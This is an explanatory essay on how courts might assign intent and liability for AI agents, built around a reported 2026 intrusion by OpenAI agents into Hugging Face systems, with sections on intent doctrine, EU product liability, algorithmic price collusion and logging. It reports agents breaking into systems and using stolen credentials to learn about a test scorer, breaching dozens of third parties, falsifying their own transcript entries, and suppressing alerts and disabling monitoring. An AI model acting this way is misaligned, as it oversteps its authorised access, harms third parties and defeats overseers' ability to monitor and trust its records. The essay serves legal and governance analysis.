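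Because the three investigators had only six days on site and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They checked what they could, but it made mistakes they didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule that out.

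A biased analyst would most likely understate how deceptive the agents were. It seems to have less reason to invent an interest in the scorer, since wanting to fool the scorer is no more flattering to the agents than wanting to steal the answers. Ordinary mistakes are probably a greater threat than bias to the conclusion about motive.

OpenAI also helped choose the seven questions the investigation covered. These left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies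 from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

We also shouldn't count the two August reports as independent evidence. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, and both reports relied on data from OpenAI. If that data was misleading, both reports could be wrong in the same way.

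### Part of a wider pattern

In September, OpenAI published more evidence about the wider pattern in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company says it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue, but now says the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* had already described the attack as a natural extension of the odd ways in which AIs have cheated on tests for years, and called it a mistake to play it down as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue.

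On 28 July, OpenAI described only a few cases in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. By late September, it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes milder problems such as agents posting unwanted material on other people's websites. But a false belief about ExploitGym's scorer can't explain what agents did in unrelated tasks. Those actions require the more general explanation that the models tend to turn to forbidden methods when they get stuck.

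California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. That argument depends on what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment, regardless of what the agents were trying to achieve.

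## Holding someone responsible when intention cannot be shown

A court that has to decide what OpenAI knew can't observe this directly, just as it can't see into a human defendant's mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English judge who told a murder jury that it couldn't "take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind". Jurors have to infer intent from what the defendant did and said. English and American courts both tried to make this easier with a presumption that went too far.

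### How courts infer intention from conduct

In 1960, a London policeman told a driver, Jim Smith, to pull over. There were stolen goods in the car, so Smith accelerated with the policeman clinging to the side. The policeman fell in front of another car and died. In *DPP v Smith*, the House of Lords restored Smith's murder conviction and held that it didn't matter what he had foreseen. If an ordinary person would have seen serious injury as the natural and probable result, the law treated Smith as having intended it.

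The rule starts from a good inference. If 95 in 100 drivers who did what Smith did would realise how dangerous it was, the conduct is strong evidence of what the driver foresaw. But under the rule the other five are also guilty of murder, whatever the evidence about their state of mind.

Parliament ended the rule with section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury no longer has to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was natural and probable. It must consider all the evidence, and the obviousness of the result is only one piece of circumstantial evidence.

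English law can still treat a result as intended when the defendant was not aiming at it. Under *R v Woollin*, a case about a father who threw his baby son onto a hard surface, a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was virtually certain and the defendant realised this, which lawyers call oblique intent. In one of Ashton's examples, a man blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die but not wishing to kill them. The law can count their deaths as intended, although they would be a side effect under the earlier counterfactual tests.

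The American case is *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing it purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because jurors might have thought they had to presume intention, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. The Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

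Juries in both countries may still infer intention from conduct, and they are fairly good at it because they know what people usually notice and expect. They have no such knowledge of AI systems. Ashton points out that two algorithms can have quite different designs, and that either may lack a given piece of common sense.

### Defining intention so that it can be tested

Ashton's answer is to define intention without mentioning a human mind. In slightly simplified form, a system directly intends a result of its action if:

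1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. Either it aims at the result, or, by its own estimate, some other action would have been less likely to cause it.

It also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve such a result. The result needn't be likely, since an assassin who takes a shot that is very unlikely to succeed still intends to kill.

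The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly meet the definition. They could have stopped, they expected the break-in to work, and it was a means of learning about the scorer. Their false belief about the scorer makes no difference, because only their own estimates count.

The second half of condition 4 is a problem because it implies that the tactical bomber from the earlier example directly intends deaths that he regrets. He could have stayed at home, which would have been less likely to kill civilians. Similarly, suppose a delivery robot takes a fast route with a two in a million chance of hitting someone, although a slower route has a one in a million chance. If it hits someone, the definition implies that it intended to. Ashton defends the clause by saying that courts already reason this way, for example when someone aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But he admits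 that a car that followed it as a rule might never leave the garage.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) avoids this problem by counting only results that the agent desires. This excludes the passengers on the aeroplane, so oblique intent needs a separate test. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion to Ashton's article, provides one that can be applied without knowing the system's utility function (the values it puts on outcomes). This is an advantage because many goals can fit the same behaviour.

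The best objection to this approach is that the test still requires knowing what the system foresaw. Ashton assumes that a court with access to an algorithm could observe its predictions. That may be true of a program that calculates explicit probabilities, but he acknowledges that some learning algorithms make no explicit predictions. A language model's written account of what it expects can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic at first accepted Claude's statements that its targets were simulated, and later withdrew its conclusion.

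Finding intention in an AI system also doesn't make anyone guilty. A person can be an accomplice only to a crime, and under the law an AI system can't commit one. Ashton thinks the system's intention might still be useful evidence of its owner's state of mind. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose letting courts use a list of factors to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. The law would still have to specify which person or company is responsible for that conduct.

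### Judging the people who built or used it

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that the people and companies using them shouldn't escape liability as a result. They want courts to ask whether those people and companies took reasonable care in designing, training, supervising and deploying the program, and they think replacing a human worker with a machine shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

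American courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose that isolating a test environment properly costs \$50,000 and reduces the chance of a \$10 million break-in from 3% to 1%. That prevents an average of \$200,000 in harm, so a company that skips it looks careless. The agents' motive isn't part of the calculation, although it may affect the 3% estimate. A company that knows its models try forbidden methods when they get stuck should expect a break-in to be more likely during a very hard test.

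This works well when everyone agrees on what the harm is, but badly when intention is what makes an act wrong. In financial markets, for example, "spoofing" means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Honest traders also cancel orders often, so if a trading program has no intentions, it is hard to say what its owner should have taken care to prevent.

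Ayres and Balkin's second proposal would cover such cases. Courts would treat any reasonably foreseeable result of a program's actions as intended. This is close to the rule in *DPP v Smith*, which Parliament abolished for people. Ayres and Balkin defend using it for programs by arguing that tests of actual intention exist mainly to protect human freedom. A person may keep quiet for fear that a court will misjudge her, but a program has no such fear.

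That reply leaves out the company that has to pay. It may well respond to the risk by restricting a useful program, which would leave its users worse off too. The presumption also seems much easier to defend in a claim for compensation than in a criminal trial, where *Sandstrom* would protect a human defendant from a similar one.

### Shifting the burden of proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, requires neither intention nor carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Since an outsider may be unable to prove much about the inside of an AI system, the directive adds several forms of help:

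- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
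- If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, causation or both. The claimant must first show that what the court is to presume is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption.

Presuming a defect when a company withholds its records often also makes sense as an inference. Suppose half of companies with damaging records would withhold them, but only one in twenty with harmless records would. Withholding then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a 20% probability of a defect to about 71%. If companies with harmless records withheld them just as often, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the ratio would be 1 and the presumption would only penalize silence.

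The last presumption is more open to objection. Suppose the evidence makes a defect 60% likely. A carmaker might rebut the presumption by taking the brakes apart, but the developer of a large neural network may understand its behaviour little better than the claimant does. If the developer can never rebut the presumption, it will pay in every such case, including the 40% in which its product had no defect. A defender of the directive can answer that the developer chose to sell something it couldn't explain, and that it can insure itself more easily than an injured customer can.

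Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for things used professionally. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used it. Even an injured individual would probably have struggled to bring a claim, because OpenAI had never put the research prototype on the market.

### When pricing algorithms stop competing

Pricing algorithms are a hard case for all three answers. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each pay €1.00 a litre for fuel and can charge either €2.00 or €1.75. Together they sell 20,000 litres a day. If their prices are equal, each sells half, and otherwise the cheaper station sells 18,000.

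| This station's price | The other station's price | This station's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | €2.00 | €10,000 |
| €1.75 | €2.00 | €13,500 |
| €1.75 | €1.75 | €7,500 |
| €2.00 | €1.75 | €2,000 |

On any single day, each station does better at €1.75, whatever the other does. But they meet every day. If one cuts its price and the other responds by charging €1.75 for ever, the first gains €3,500 once and then loses €2,500 every day. Let $\delta$ be how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

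$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-\delta} \ge 13{,}500 + \frac{7{,}500\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least about 0.58. Two reasonably patient owners can therefore keep prices high without ever speaking.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to do this. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate $Q$ of how good each price $p$ is in each situation $s$. Here the situation was the prices that all the sellers had charged in the previous period. After each sale, the algorithm updates its estimate:

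$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $s'$ is the situation that follows. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they couldn't send messages. With two sellers, they typically ended up with about 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over a competitive market.

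High prices alone might have meant that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This is the thermostat test from the discussion of purpose, and the result is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

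The simulated algorithms needed a very large number of periods to learn this, so real sellers might not wait that long. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect among German petrol stations. They couldn't see which stations used algorithms, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted algorithms.

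Competition law is hard to apply here because it mostly prohibits agreements. US law requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy", and EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". If the two owners fix a price over lunch, they break the law, even if software then carries out the plan. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States after he and other poster sellers agreed on prices and used algorithms to apply them. But if each owner separately realizes that a price war would be foolish, neither breaks the law just by acting on that. Courts look for messages or meetings to tell these cases apart, but the algorithms left no such evidence.

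Ashton's definition might count the high price as a means to profit, but the definition requires a prediction, and a Q-learner doesn't explicitly predict what its rival will do. A duty of care doesn't help much when charging a high price is lawful, and the product liability directive doesn't cover customers who have merely paid too much.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to audit the pricing data without looking for an agreement or an intention. For each price a seller used, the auditor asks how much more it would have earned by replacing that price with another one, if its rivals' prices had stayed as they were. The average gain from the best replacements is

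$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

where $p_t$ is the price on day $t$, $u_t$ is the profit from any price on that day, and $\sigma$ is a rule for replacing one price with another. This quantity is the seller's calibrated regret. A station that competes at €1.75 has a regret of zero. One that keeps to €2.00 alongside its rival has a regret of €3,500 a day. A competent seller wouldn't give up that much unless it expected its rival to react, so it fails the audit.

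An incompetent seller can also fail the audit, because the audit can't distinguish a clumsy algorithm from a collusive one. That may be acceptable for a regulator, which can require sellers to use algorithms that pass. The auditor also has to estimate what would have happened at other prices, which is difficult if the algorithm rarely tried any.

In a follow-up, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) point out that a seller can cheat by exaggerating its costs. If the station claims to pay €1.44 a litre for fuel, its profit appears to be €5,600 at €2.00 and €5,580 if it undercuts, so its regret disappears. The auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of reasonable costs, which is easy enough to get for petrol but may be harder for a hotel room.

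### Does autonomy excuse the company?

After the Hugging Face intrusion, people disagreed about whether OpenAI could blame its agents. According to the Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thinks that describing the agent as acting on its own makes OpenAI look less responsible than it is. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called the attack "almost entirely self-directed".

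Both can be right, because the agents chose their target without instructions, and people decided to run them with reduced safeguards in a test environment that turned out to have a way out. If a dog escapes through a broken fence, its owner isn't excused because the dog chose which neighbour to bite. The owner has more reason to check the fence carefully if the dog is less predictable.

California has largely settled the point for civil cases. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. Air Canada had argued something similar, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, after the chatbot promised a passenger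 a discount that didn't exist. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Business groups worried that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation and foreseeability. The final law expressly allows such evidence, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case.

That last requirement matters for a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed against OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing access to them, "knowingly and without permission". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove that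 OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI's staff seem to have discovered the attack only after it was over.

LASST could argue that the company knew enough from its agents' earlier behaviour. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat a deliberate refusal to find out as knowledge, but failing to notice is not the same as refusing to find out. The agents knew that they had no permission, but their knowledge isn't automatically the company's.

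LASST may also struggle to show that it has a right to sue. It says it hasn't been hacked itself, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), but the state unfair competition law it relies on generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has shown no interest in suing. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies settled the matter when Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives it less restricted access to models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate,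 raises liability questions*.

California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, avoids most of these problems. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its safeguards, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to attack Hugging Face. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment. He also points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is close to the approach of Ayres and Balkin, who would judge the people involved by what they should have expected.

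OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may show that the problem is difficult, but not that OpenAI took reasonable care. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although most tug owners didn't supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

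No court had ruled on California's claims by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

In *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December on a case that has moved further. A federal judge in California dismissed parts of Amazon's suit over Perplexity's AI tool, which visits Amazon's website, but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. Perplexity presumably meant its tool to visit the site, so we may not learn much from the ruling about agents that nobody sent.

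### Records instead of inference

Every approach so far needs somebody to sue, but an observer may not know whose agent acted. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's point that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and question. An AI agent, by contrast, sometimes has no identifiable human behind it.

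One remedy is to make agents carry identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that would show which agent is acting, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. If OpenAI's agents had attached an identifier to their requests, Hugging Face could have named their operator on the first day, without waiting for two companies to compare credentials.

However, agents that were breaking into a system might have removed the identifier. A cryptographic signature would make it harder to forge, but these agents were good at stealing credentials, and a stolen signing key would lead investigators to an innocent company. A valid identifier is therefore strong evidence linking an action to the identifier's owner only if the owner kept the key safe. A missing identifier is informative only where honest agents nearly always carry one, which websites could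 encourage by refusing to deal with agents that don't identify themselves.

The other remedy is to keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and will require the companies responsible for them to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs would also support the product liability directive, because a court can't order a company to disclose records it never made. In California, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and published detailed reports.

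A log is useful only if the agent can't alter it, so it has to be kept somewhere the agent can't write to, and preferably under someone else's control. The agents in the July attack falsified entries in some of their own transcripts. OpenAI has since reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

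Even a complete and honest log mostly shows who did what, rather than why. A year of prices from the two petrol stations would show the same €2.00 every day whether their owners had agreed on it, their algorithms had learned to retaliate, or neither algorithm had ever tried another price. To find out which, an investigator would have to force a price cut and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did. That requires a working copy of each algorithm as it was at the time, but the AI Act's logging duty covers the events, not the system that produced them.
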